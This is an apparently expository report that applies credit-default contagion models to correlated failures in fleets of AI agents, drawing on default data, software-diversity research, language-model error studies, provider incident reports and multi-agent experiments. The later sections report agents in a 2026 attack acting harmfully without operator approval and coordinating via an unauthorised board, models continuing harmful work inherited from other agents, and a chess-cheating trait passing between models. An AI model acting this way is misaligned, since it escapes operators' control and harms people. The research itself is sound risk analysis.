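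Annual counts also hide changes in the default probability within a year, such as a rise in spring and a fall by winter. Mori's *Temporal Coarse-Graining of Latent Default-Probability Paths Generates Effective Default Correlation* (2026) finds that the parameters of both the Davis-Lo and Vasicek models can reflect these changes. An estimate of q from annual counts may therefore be positive even if no company infected another. Conversely, infection that spreads over several months can be mistaken for a bad year for all companies.

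### Estimates from market prices

Market prices offer another check on the tail. The iTraxx Europe index covers 125 European companies, and investors can buy protection against a slice, or tranche, of the losses from their defaults. If creditors recover 40% of what a defaulting company owes, the usual assumption, each default causes a loss of 0.48% on the whole index. A tranche that covers losses between 12% and 20% then pays out only if more than 25 companies default. Its price reflects both how likely investors think such a large cluster of defaults is and the extra return they demand for bearing the risk.

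Rullière and colleagues fitted a version of their extension to five tranche prices and the price of the whole index on two dates, 31 August 2005 and 31 March 2008. They let the direct default probability vary at random and kept q constant. The typical error was 64% of the market price in 2005 and 25% in 2008. In 2005 the model's price for protection on the 12–20% tranche was 1 basis point (a hundredth of a percent) a year, compared with a market price of 9. For the tranche just below, the model's price was 1 and the market's was 15. So the fitted tail was again too light, at least in 2005, the calmer year.

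Leaving out the riskiest tranche and the index reduced the errors to 22% in 2005 and 0.2% in 2008. The 2008 figure is weak evidence for the model because the fit used three parameters to match four prices. The estimate of q also varied with the prices that Rullière and colleagues included. For the same day in 2008, it was 0, 4%, 6% or 27%. The fit to all six prices gave 0, which reduces the model to an ordinary mixture model without infection. They also found that the results depended on where the fitting procedure started. They suggest that contagion improved pricing in the crisis, but they did not measure how much by running a calibration with q fixed at zero.

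Torri and colleagues compared their own infection model with a common-factor model, using tranche prices from 1,457 trading days between October 2019 and May 2025. Neither model alone priced the tranches well. During the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, the common-factor model's average error was more than twice that of the infection model with equally infective companies. In 2021, a calmer year, that infection model's error was about 60% higher than the common-factor model's. A version that made banks four times as infective as other companies had a smaller error than the common-factor model in both periods, so which model fits better depends on how infective each company is assumed to be.

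Torri and colleagues got the best fit from their combined model, in which either infection or the common factor operates. In both early 2020 and 2021, its average error was less than a third of the error of the other two models that treat companies as equally infective. Some of this improvement is expected, because the combined model has three adjustable parameters and the simpler models have one each. Torri and colleagues refitted the parameters every day and did not test whether the fitted values could predict later prices.

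### The dispute over shared factors

Researchers were using records of individual companies to debate infection long before Mori's study. Most credit models assume conditional independence, meaning that once the factors that drive default risk are known, one company's default doesn't change the probability of another's. Das and colleagues tested this assumption on 2,770 US non-financial companies, with 495 defaults between 1979 and 2004.

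For each company and month, they estimated a default intensity, which is the expected rate of default given the company's debts relative to its assets, its recent stock return, the short-term interest rate and the stock market's return. They then divided the record into periods with the same expected number of defaults, so the periods were short in recessions and long in booms. If defaults are conditionally independent, the number in each period follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean.

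For stretches with about 10 expected defaults, the actual variance was 20 instead of the predicted 10, and the worst quarter of the stretches averaged 16.1 defaults instead of 13.7. The shared factors still explained most of the clustering. To reproduce the rest, Das and colleagues had to add a correlation of only 1% to 4% to a model similar to Vasicek's, whereas earlier estimates of the total correlation were around 14% to 20%.

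Infection could explain this remainder, but so could errors in the intensities, since a factor missing from the estimates would also make defaults cluster. Das and colleagues acknowledged this and found that growth in US industrial production was probably one such factor. Adding it weakened the result slightly but did not remove it.

Lando and Nielsen (2010), in *Correlation in corporate defaults*, used almost the same defaults with different intensities and could no longer reject conditional independence. They describe the method as mainly a test of whether the intensities are right. Kramer and Löffler (2010), in *Corporate bond defaults are consistent with conditional independence*, found that more than half of the defaults in their data clustered around the 1st and 15th of the month, when many bond payments are due. After they allowed for this pattern and estimated each month's intensities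 only from information available beforehand, most of the tests no longer rejected conditional independence. They attribute the one exception to intensities that were too high.

*Exploring the sources of default clustering* (Azizpour, Giesecke and Schwenkler, 2018) allowed for hidden shared factors as well as observed ones and still found strong evidence of contagion. Once the model included contagion and both kinds of factor, no significant clustering was left to explain. This is probably the best evidence of infection among companies, meaning that defaults raise the risk of other defaults, but it isn't evidence that the Davis-Lo formula describes how they do so.

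Hidden factors and contagion can also be hard to tell apart in principle. Schwenkler notes in *Exploring the sources of loan default clustering using survival analysis with frailty* that researchers first treated the hidden factor as little more than a statistical residual. More recently, they have interpreted it as a form of contagion through information, in which investors who see one company in distress become less willing to finance others.

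### From companies to agents

The record of company defaults is a strong reason not to use the Davis-Lo model with a constant direct failure probability, p, for the agent fleet. That version underestimated company defaults in the worst years, even though the companies had different products, managers and lenders. Agents on one base model have much more in common, so p could vary more from month to month. Variation in p is therefore the first thing to add. Adding infection as well may then lower the tail estimate, as it did for companies.

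The timing problem also applies to agents. If an operator installs updates on Monday mornings, failures will cluster on Mondays without any agent infecting another. A rise in attacks or a harder set of customer requests would have a similar effect. An estimate of q that ignores such changes will probably be too high.

The model assumes that every member of the pool has the same p, which suits agents better than companies. Speculative-grade companies defaulted about 27 times as often as investment-grade ones. A hundred customer-service agents with the same weights and similar instructions come much closer to having the same p.

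The numerical estimates from company defaults don't apply to AI agents, and a comparable record for agents will be hard to collect. An operator would need almost nine years to gather 104 monthly counts and would probably replace the base model several times in that period. Each replacement could change both p and q, so the later counts would come from a different fleet.

A century of default data is little help in estimating the chance of losing half of a pool, because even in the worst year fewer than one in ten rated companies defaulted. With Mori's fitted parameters, the Vasicek model predicts that at least half of them would default about once in 2.6 billion years. The bad-update fleet loses half its agents about once in 200 months, through a kind of failure that has no counterpart in Moody's record.

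## Testing whether direct failures are independent

The Davis-Lo model assumes that direct failures are independent. Credit researchers could test such assumptions only on the one historical record they had. With a base model, researchers can repeat the same task a hundred times with the weights fixed, changing one condition at a time.

### Separate requests and separate random numbers

A language model's answers are partly random. At each step the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and a program called a sampler picks one using random numbers. Those numbers come from a generator started from a chosen value called the seed. Two agents with different seeds draw unrelated random numbers.

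If the weights are fixed and known, each agent has its own seed, and each agent's customer requests are drawn independently from the same pool, then the agents share no source of randomness. Their direct failures are therefore independent, and the model's assumption holds exactly. This is true even if the base model is very unreliable or some requests are much harder than others. An agent that fails probably got a hard request, but that doesn't make the next agent's request more likely to be hard.

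Software can still link the answers by accident. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for such links by having small language models make repeated passes through the same set of questions. With fixed weights, a model has the same chance of answering a given question correctly on every pass, so gaps in its knowledge can't explain why it would tend to get two questions right on the same passes. If it does show that pattern, something else that the questions share within a pass must be responsible.

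Ali put the results in a table with a row for each pass and a column for each question, and dropped the questions that a model got right on fewer than 5% or more than 95% of passes. Meta's Llama-3-8B had 173 questions left, which make nearly 15,000 pairs. The correlation of any one pair is too noisy to mean much, so Ali pooled them by calculating the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. If n questions all have correlation κ with one another, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + (n − 1)κ, so many weak correlations can produce a large eigenvalue. Chance alone produces eigenvalues up to about (1 + √γ)², where γ is the number of questions divided by the number of passes. With 173 questions and 100 passes, this limit is 5.36. The largest eigenvalue Ali found was 4.97.

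In twelve runs on general-knowledge, common-sense and maths questions, every answer had its own seed, and no eigenvalue exceeded its limit. In three more runs, Ali made all the questions in a pass share either a seed or a few-shot prompt, which shows the model some solved examples before the question. All three eigenvalues exceeded their limits. With a shared seed, Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, had an eigenvalue of 10.0 against a limit of 2.7. With a shared few-shot prompt, Qwen had 4.8 against 3.9, and Llama had 11.3 against 6.9.

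The questions were multiple choice, and with a shared seed, random numbers that favoured the letter B on one question favoured it on all the others in the pass. This made a correct answer more likely on questions whose answer was B and less likely on the rest, so the number of correct answers per pass varied no more than under independence. An operator who kept only a monthly count of failures would not have noticed this link. The shared prompt did increase the variation for Llama, which tended to copy the letters of the solved examples. The variance of its number of correct answers was 1.5 times the value under independence.

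The solved examples created dependence because they changed from pass to pass. If all 100 customer-service agents have the same instructions and nobody edits them, the instructions only help determine p, but an edit that affects every agent in the same month is a shared cause.

Ali's test has limits that matter for a fleet. The repeated runs used models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026, and short answers rather than a month of actions. The test can also miss correlations that are weak or limited to a few questions. Ali added a correlation of about 0.025 between all the questions in simulated data, close to the 0.027 in the bad-update fleet. The test detected it every time with 173 questions but only 47% of the time with 43. When the added correlation covered only nine questions, the test missed it in at least three-quarters of the simulations,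 even at the highest strength Ali tried.

The test may also miss a rare event. An event that affects one pass in 200 has a 61% chance of not occurring in a hundred passes. The twelve runs are good evidence that sampling noise is independent, but they can't rule out an occasional month in which many agents fail together.

### When agents meet the same input

Independence breaks down when several agents face the same request, even if their seeds differ. Let p(x) be the probability that an agent fails on input x. For a given x, two agents with separate seeds fail independently, so both fail with probability p(x)². Averaging over the inputs that might come up gives

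P(both fail) = average of p(x)² = m² + variance of p(x)

where m is the average of p(x). Independence would give only m². The variance can't be negative, so assuming independence never overstates the chance of joint failure, and the two are equal only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose the failure rate is 5% because every agent always fails on the same 5% of inputs. Two agents that receive the same input then fail together 5% of the time, compared with 0.25% if their failures were independent. The table compares this case with three others that have the same failure rate.

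| How the 5% failure rate arises | Two agents both fail | Correlation | 50 or more of 100 agents fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of failure on every input | 0.25% | 0 | 7 in 10^38 |
| 25% chance on one input in five | 1.25% | 0.21 | 1 in 75 million |
| 50% chance on one input in ten | 2.5% | 0.47 | 5.4% |
| Certain failure on one input in twenty | 5% | 1 | 5% |

The correlation roughly doubles between the second and third rows, but the chance that half the agents fail together rises by a factor of about four million. Such a failure requires inputs on which each agent fails about half the time or more.

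The argument comes from research on software for aircraft and other critical systems. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that versions of a program written separately by different teams don't necessarily fail independently, so a majority vote among them may be less reliable than engineers had hoped. They defined a function that gives, for each input, the proportion of programmers whose version would fail on it, and proved that versions fail independently only if this proportion is the same for practically all inputs.

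Their illustration uses two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. The effect can be far larger in software. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five possible inputs in which a randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. Two programs fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

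Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture the problem. In one of their examples, programs fail on 0.02% of inputs on average, and no input causes more than 10% of them to fail. A majority vote among five versions lowers the failure rate by a factor of about 100, whereas a calculation assuming independence gives a factor of more than 100,000. If instead 60% of programs fail on some inputs, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong on those inputs.

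Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the argument to programs that come from different development methods. If programs from methods A and B fail on input x with probabilities p_A(x) and p_B(x), the chance of joint failure is m_A · m_B plus the covariance of p_A(x) and p_B(x). The covariance can be negative if the inputs on which one method tends to fail are easy for the other, and the two versions then fail together less often than they would if they were independent. This is the best case for an operator who moves half the agents to a second base model, but Littlewood, Popov and Strigini warn against simply assuming it in a real application.

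In the best-known experiment on this subject, John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had 27 students write the same missile-defence program and found far more joint failures than expected if the programs failed independently. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the same specification to agents built on 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Forty-eight programs passed an initial screening, and Ron and colleagues ran each on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected under independence.

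Many programs made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them. Of the 210 pairs among the 21 programs that failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs. Changing the agent software made little difference, since 65% of pairs from the same software matched exactly and so did 55% of pairs from different software. A vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but it lowered the 95th percentile only from 429 to 419.

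### How alike copies of one model are

Agents on one base model have much more in common than programs by different authors. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a case closer to theirs, in which two checks on a satellite catalogue relied on the same set of constants, so no input could make them disagree about a status code. The paper contrasts this with separately written programs, whose authors can at least read a specification differently.

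Sampling lets agents that share a model answer differently, but sometimes they rarely do. Of the 500 general-knowledge questions that Ali gave to Qwen2.5-7B, only 43 had a pass rate between 5% and 95%. The model got each of the other 457 almost always right or almost always wrong. None of the 24 models Ali compared, including this one, answered more than 73% of the questions correctly, so Qwen must have got many questions almost always wrong. These figures imply that if two copies answer the same question, their errors have a correlation of at least about two-thirds. The much weaker SmolLM2-1.7B had 406 questions in the middle range, so its copies would disagree far more often.

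An operator can also turn off random sampling so that a model always picks the most probable token. Ali ran the 24 models this way twice, and only 6 of 48,000 answers changed. Agents that carry out long tasks have more chances to diverge than models that answer multiple-choice questions. Still, if 100 copies receive the same question with the same instructions, a correlation near one between their failures is realistic.

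Customers' questions determine how often agents receive the same input. Suppose the base model always makes a costly mistake when someone asks about one obscure refund rule. If customers bring up the rule independently in about one conversation in 34,000, each agent has a 5.8% chance of failing in a month, and the failures are independent. If customers instead ask about the rule only when it is in the news, and this leads them to ask all 100 agents in one month out of 17, each agent still fails in 5.8% of months, but all 100 fail together. The model's weights are the same in both cases, so testing the base model alone can't determine how correlated failures are across a fleet.

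### A flaw that nobody has found

The calculation for separate inputs assumed that the analyst knows p. But the base model may have a flaw that nobody has found, and this uncertainty makes failures dependent from the analyst's point of view even if the agents never share an input.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the base model has a certain flaw. With the flaw, each agent fails in 40% of months, and without it in 2%. The overall probability that an agent fails in a given month is again 5.8%. An analyst who knew whether the flaw was there would treat the agents as independent. For an analyst who doesn't know, seeing one agent fail raises the probability of the flaw from 10% to 69%. The chance that a second agent also failed that month then rises from 5.8% to 28%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.24 between the two agents' failures.

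The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that this pattern is very general. Suppose the analyst has no reason to tell the agents apart, which makes them exchangeable, and could in principle keep adding more of the same kind. De Finetti's theorem states that the analyst's probabilities must then have the form

P(a given k of n agents fail and the rest do not) = average of θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k)

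where θ is an unknown failure probability and the average is over the analyst's beliefs about it. In other words, they must form a mixture model. The failures are independent only if the analyst is certain of θ. For agents on a new base model, hardly anyone could be.

De Finetti's θ looks just like the randomly changing monthly failure probability in the bad-update fleet, but the two behave differently over time. A bad update affects one month in 200, whereas an undiscovered flaw is present either every month or never. In the example, the probability of 50 or more failures next month is about 1 in 370. This figure averages over two cases. If the flaw exists, the probability is 2.7% every month, and if it doesn't, the probability is practically zero. In neither case will such months occur at a long-run rate of 1 in 370.

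A flaw this active would soon be noticed, because a month with 40 failures is easy to tell from a month with two. The dangerous flaws need a rare trigger. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that the agents share a flaw that would cause a mass failure as soon as a certain kind of request arrived, and such requests arrive in one month out of 200. Two years without a mass failure would lower that probability only to 9%, so a record like this is weak evidence that the agents' failures are independent.

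The Davis-Lo model with a fixed p cannot represent this uncertainty. The extension that draws p at random can, as long as the analyst separates the part of p that changes every month from the part that is constant but unknown.

### Different models make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured shared errors between different language models much more often than between copies of the same model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public set of model evaluations. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. In a second comparison, of 349 models on questions with more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

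These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they measure how similar the models' mistakes are, not how often both models fail. Kim and colleagues also found more agreement between more accurate models, even after allowing for shared developers and designs. This matters more for the future because switching to a better base model could make a fleet's failures rarer but more similar to those of competing fleets.

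*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) does report joint failure. Kohli asked nine models from seven families to judge how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Each model was wrong on 28% to 36% of 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%). If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391.

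Kohli converts the correlation into an effective number of independent votes,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

which gives 2.18 for k = 9. Even an unlimited number of similar judges could not exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes. For the bad-update fleet the formula gives 27, the same as the diversity score, and it can miss the tail in the same way. Two truly independent judges with these error rates would both be wrong on about 10.5% of items, twice as often as all nine were.

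The panel also provides a rare test of the Davis-Lo model, because no judge saw another's answer and infection was therefore impossible. In a beta mixture model, the error probability varies from item to item according to a beta distribution. When fitted to the average error rate and the correlation, this model predicts that all nine judges will be wrong on 4.7% of items and all nine right on 29%. The observed figures are 5.1% and 29%. Fitting the Davis-Lo model to the same average and correlation gives a direct failure probability p of about 9% and an infection probability q of about 40%. It then predicts that all nine will be wrong on only 1.9% of items and all nine right on 42%. An analyst who ignored shared difficulty would therefore infer a high infection probability among judges that never communicated, and would still underestimate how often all nine are wrong by more than half.

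Part of the correlation comes from the choice of items. A third of them were sentences on which people disagreed a great deal, so a "wrong" answer may be a reasonable minority view. Kohli measured this effect by shuffling each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement. The shuffled errors had a correlation of 0.06, compared with 0.391 for the actual errors, so human disagreement accounts for only a small part of the correlation, and something else made the same items hard for all nine models.

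In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' responses together, as a sign of shared patterns in the text. Among 38 models, pairs with fewer shared patterns chose the same wrong answers less often on all ten benchmarks, although the association was modest (an average rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for meaning and ability). Using this measure to pick panels of five models removed about one in ten wrong answers under majority vote.

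All of this is indirect evidence about copies of one model. On the same inputs, copies should fail together at least as often as different models with similar abilities. Suppose half of all models always fail on a certain input and the other half never do. Two models picked independently both fail with probability 1/4, but two copies of one randomly picked model both fail with probability 1/2, because if one fails, so does the other. In general, the probability that two copies both fail is the average of the models' squared failure probabilities, which is never smaller than the square of their average, the probability for two independently picked models. A correlation of about 0.4 between different models is therefore better read as a lower bound for copies than as an estimate.

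That floor applies only when copies answer the same questions, as the models did in all of these studies, but customer-service agents mostly answer different ones. The benchmarks also measure ordinary wrong answers, which are common, whereas the fleet example concerns costly mistakes, which occur in about one conversation in 34,000. The result from nine judges therefore does not by itself justify using 0.39 in a fleet model.

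### What providers have reported

Incidents at the companies that run base models are more direct evidence, because they affect many copies at once. The table lists events at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

| Event | Dates | Requests or users affected |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error for Sonnet 4 | From 5 August 2025 | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Errors in Sonnet 4.5 with very long inputs | 10 January 2026, about an hour | No share given |
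| Lower default reasoning effort in Claude Code | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Most users kept the new default |
| Fault that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| New instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April 2026 | No share given; scores on one evaluation fell by 3% |

The best figures are for the routing error, which sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a summary of Anthropic's account, puts the initial share at 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests and reports that a load-balancing change on 29 August sent more requests to the wrong servers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) gives 16% for the worst hour, on 31 August. Two other bugs began on 25 and 26 August. Anthropic's status entry *Model output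 quality* (2025) marked the incident as resolved on 17 September.

The damage depended heavily on how customers reached the model. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one request misrouted. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Agents with the same weights can therefore have quite different exposure to a shared cause if they run on different servers.

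Misrouting even 0.8% of requests would affect practically all 100 agents in the example fleet, about 16 times each, because each agent has 2,000 conversations a month. How many would fail depends on how much more likely a costly mistake is in a misrouted conversation. If it were 100 times as likely, the monthly failure rate would rise from 5.8% to about 10%. The misrouting rate peaked at 16% for only an hour, but if it had stayed there all month, the failure rate would have risen to 63% on the same assumption, slightly more than in the hypothetical bad month used so far.

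Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers the three changes of spring 2026. The instruction to write less, which told Claude to use at most 25 words between actions and 100 in its final responses, is a real example of an edit that affects many agents at once. It passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of evaluations revealed the 3% drop. The three changes affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Users began to complain in early March, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from normal variation. An operator with 100 agents would probably have found this even harder.

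Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Sonnet 4.5 1M context* (2026) covers the January fault. That fault matters less here because an agent that only stops answering hasn't failed by the example's definition. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, by contrast, changed what the model wrote.

Misbehaviour that recurs across many agents would be the most worrying kind of shared failure, but the data on it are poor. Tieman and Markou mention a 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which hundreds of agents acted harmfully without any operator's approval. They report that few of the agents involved refused, but not what share of all running agents took part. The agents also coordinated, so some of the failures may have spread between them.

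At least one of the listed faults was active in five of the nine calendar months from August 2025 to April 2026. Shared causes therefore seem to be much more common than in the bad-update fleet, where one occurs in one month out of 200, but most seem to be much milder. A mild shared cause acting alone adds almost nothing to the risk that many agents fail at once. For example, if it raised every agent's failure probability to 10% for a month, 50 failures among 100 agents would still be practically impossible.

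With infection, a rare shared cause can make large simultaneous failures much more likely while barely changing the overall failure rate. Suppose the Davis-Lo fleet has p = 1% and q = 5%, but in one month out of 200 a shared cause raises p to 10%. The overall failure rate rises only from 5.8% to 6.0%. But in the bad month, about ten agents fail directly, each of the others then has about a 40% chance of infection, and there is a 36% chance that 50 or more agents, at least half the fleet, fail. Across all months, the probability of 50 or more failures rises from 2 in 10 million to about 1 in 550.

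## Testing whether one infection probability describes how failures spread

In the last example, a shared cause alone would have brought down about ten agents. With infection, it had a 36% chance of bringing down half the fleet. The calculation used the same infection probability, q = 5%, for every pair of agents and every kind of failure. But one agent can infect another only if something passes between them, and the effect depends on what passes and how the receiving agent reacts.

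### How one agent's failure can reach another

The most obvious way for failures to spread is through messages between agents. For example, one agent writes the wrong refund amount in a handover note, and the next agent pays it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how such errors can spread unnoticed because each agent accepts the previous one's output as valid input. It adds that agents on the same model are less able to correct one another because they share blind spots.

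Shared memory and files let a failure reach agents that never exchange messages, possibly weeks later. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) studies agents that keep private memories and publish articles to a searchable web, where a false claim may outlast the agent that invented it. A shared file is an infection channel only if the agents can write to it. If 100 agents read a refund policy that only a human manager can edit, an error in the policy is a shared cause of their failures.

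Failures can also spread through workload. Suppose an operator suspends ten failed agents and gives their customers to the other 90. Each of the 90 then has 11% more conversations, which raises its monthly chance of a direct failure from 1% to about 1.1% and adds only about 0.1 failures across the fleet. The extra load becomes dangerous only if busier agents also make more mistakes per conversation, for example because the system shortens the customer history to save time.

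The slowest channel is training, in which one model learns from text that another model wrote. Failures spread this way over months, and this channel is covered separately below.

A fleet has none of these channels if its agents exchange no messages, write to no common store, have fixed weights and don't take over one another's work. Then q is zero, so all clustering must come from shared causes. Kohli's nine judges had none of these channels. Many of an insurer's clients probably have none between them either, since one company's customer-service agents rarely have contact with another's.

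Operators should check whether agents can reach one another. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 setups for running agents on separate tasks and found unplanned paths between some of them. In one default configuration, two agent environments that were supposed to be separate could exchange data over a common network. Giving each its own network blocked the exchange. Wu and colleagues also cite an investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood, which found that roughly 1,200 participants used an unauthorised message board and about 700 agents took part in the attack. Nobody has established how the agents found the board. They may have told one another, or common task instructions may have led them there separately, which would be a shared cause.

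A fleet that reads outsiders' text may have a higher q than an estimate based only on its accidental errors, because that text can carry the self-spreading attacks mentioned earlier.

### What experiments have measured

The infection probability q is the chance that a failed agent's output reaches another given agent during the month, multiplied by the chance that the receiver then fails because of it. If each failed agent reaches ten of the other 99, and half of those fail as a result, q is about 5%. Most experiments guarantee contact and measure only how often the receiver fails, so their figures are much higher than a fleet's q would be.

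Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, planted a false answer in one of six agents running on the model grok-4.3. They repeated this for 36 invented yes-or-no tasks and three networks, in which each agent had two, four and five neighbours respectively. On average, 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 neighbours adopted the false answer. This was a third of the exposed agents in every network, so extra links spread the error further only by exposing more agents.

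A similar figure comes from *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which studied debates where one of three agents started with misinformation but did not intend to deceive. Agents that disagreed with the misinformed agent switched to its answer 32% of the time, compared with 39% for an ordinary agent's answer. With only 95 debates, the difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the agents recognised the bad source and discounted it.

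*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) shows how easily one can mistake a shared weakness for infection. On 92 questions that a first agent had answered wrongly, a second agent was wrong on 75 without seeing the first agent's answer and on 86 after seeing it. The 86 errors alone would make infection look stronger than it was. Infection could be seen only on the 17 questions the second agent had answered correctly by itself, and the message turned 11 of those answers (65%) wrong. In a wider check of 82 such reversals, the second agent had copied the specific wrong answer in 77, so the message did more than cause confusion.

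Wu and colleagues tested for harmful actions rather than wrong answers. They gave four models 20 scenarios, either as a legitimate task or as work that another agent had already steered in an unsafe direction. The models took the harmful action in 0–5% of the legitimate tasks and 40–95% of the inherited ones. The 0–5% range is rough, because even no harm in 20 tasks is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%. The researchers also tested only one handover at a time and did not observe a chain. Still, the results suggest a low p with a high chance of adoption, the combination that gave the Davis-Lo model its fat tail earlier. In that example, p = 0.12% and q = 50% gave a 1-in-15 chance of losing half the fleet.

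The study closest to the Davis-Lo formula is Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*. They planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in agent teams and recorded which agents relied on it. If s_i(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the error by round t, their equation is

s_i(t + 1) = (1 − δ) · s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) · [1 − Π (1 − β · s_j(t))]

where the product runs over the agents j whose output agent i reads, β is the infection probability for one link and one round, and δ is the rate at which agents drop the error again. The square bracket is the Davis-Lo rule that one successful infection is enough. The equation fitted the average spread closely, but with very different values of β: 0.37 in teams where all agents read one another, 0.67 in teams with a central agent, and 0.92 in chains.

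| Study | What counted as infection | Share of exposed agents |
|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | Accepting a planted false report | 33% |
| *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* | Switching to a misinformed agent's answer | 32% |
| *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* | Changing a right answer to a wrong one | 65% |
| Xie and colleagues | Relying on a planted notice, per link and round | 37–92% (fitted) |
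| Wu and colleagues | Carrying out an inherited harmful action | 40–95% |

The figures differ too much, and measure too many different things, to average into a standard value.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, compared infection from one agent with a shared cause of error, using the same teams. They tested three Qwen models in six team designs, including debate, voting and a hierarchy, on questions that require facts from several documents. They gave the same false information either to every agent or to only one. The teams' accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when every agent received it, but by only about 2 to 4 points when one did. These figures measure the accuracy of a team's final answer, so they don't show how many individual agents failed. They suggest that ordinary teamwork often keeps one agent's error from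 affecting the final answer, but is much worse at doing so when every agent has the error.

### Learning from another model's outputs

A fault can pass from one model to another through subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers, and it came to prefer owls too, though the numbers had no visible connection with animals. The preference passed on when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

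Later work confirmed that preferences pass more readily between models that share a base, but found that a shared base isn't strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what two small models had in common. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the trained students showed a stronger preference than every comparison student, with a median increase among these of 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their random starting weights and the order of their training data, only 19% of students did so, with a median increase of 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the difference to the parts of a trait's internal representation that are specific to one model.

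The training method also matters. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats. A student whose weights could all change freely named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% when training could adjust the weights only in a very limited way. An operator might well use such restricted training, because it is a common and cheap way to adapt a model.

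Traits more harmful than a love of cats can also pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from a teacher that cheated at computer chess. The students tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

In the example fleet, this channel adds nothing to q within a month because the weights are fixed. It takes effect when the operator retrains the base model on the agents' own transcripts. A fault in some of those transcripts could then enter the new weights, and all 100 agents would have it from the day of the update. Transmission between models would therefore affect the fleet as a shared cause. The channel could also weaken the protection from a second base model, particularly if both models are adapted from the same original.

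### Do agents catch the same failure together?

The Davis-Lo model makes a separate random draw for each possible victim. Suppose one of 100 agents fails directly and the infection probability q is 5%. On average, about five of the other 99 then fail, and the chance that 50 or more fail is about 4 in 10^38. If the agents are instead so alike that they all accept the failed agent's message or all reject it, there is only one draw for the whole fleet. The average is still about five victims, but all 99 fail 5% of the time.

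Copies of one model are likely to behave in the second way. In Ali's test, Qwen2.5-7B answered 457 of 500 questions either almost always correctly or almost always incorrectly. A bad message is an input like any other, so if 100 such copies read the same misleading ticket in the same context, they will probably react similarly.

Niu and colleagues' experiment shows how different information can stop agents from all reacting the same way. The researchers told each agent how reliable its own evidence was, from 74% to 90%, and labelled the false report as 80% reliable. In all 420 decisions, the agents followed the more reliable source, or answered that they were unsure if the two were equal. Each of the two agents with evidence below 80% therefore accepted the false report unless it was the report's source. As a result, every trial in the fully connected network had one or two victims. Independent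 infections with a probability of one third would have produced no victims, or three or more, in about a third of the trials.

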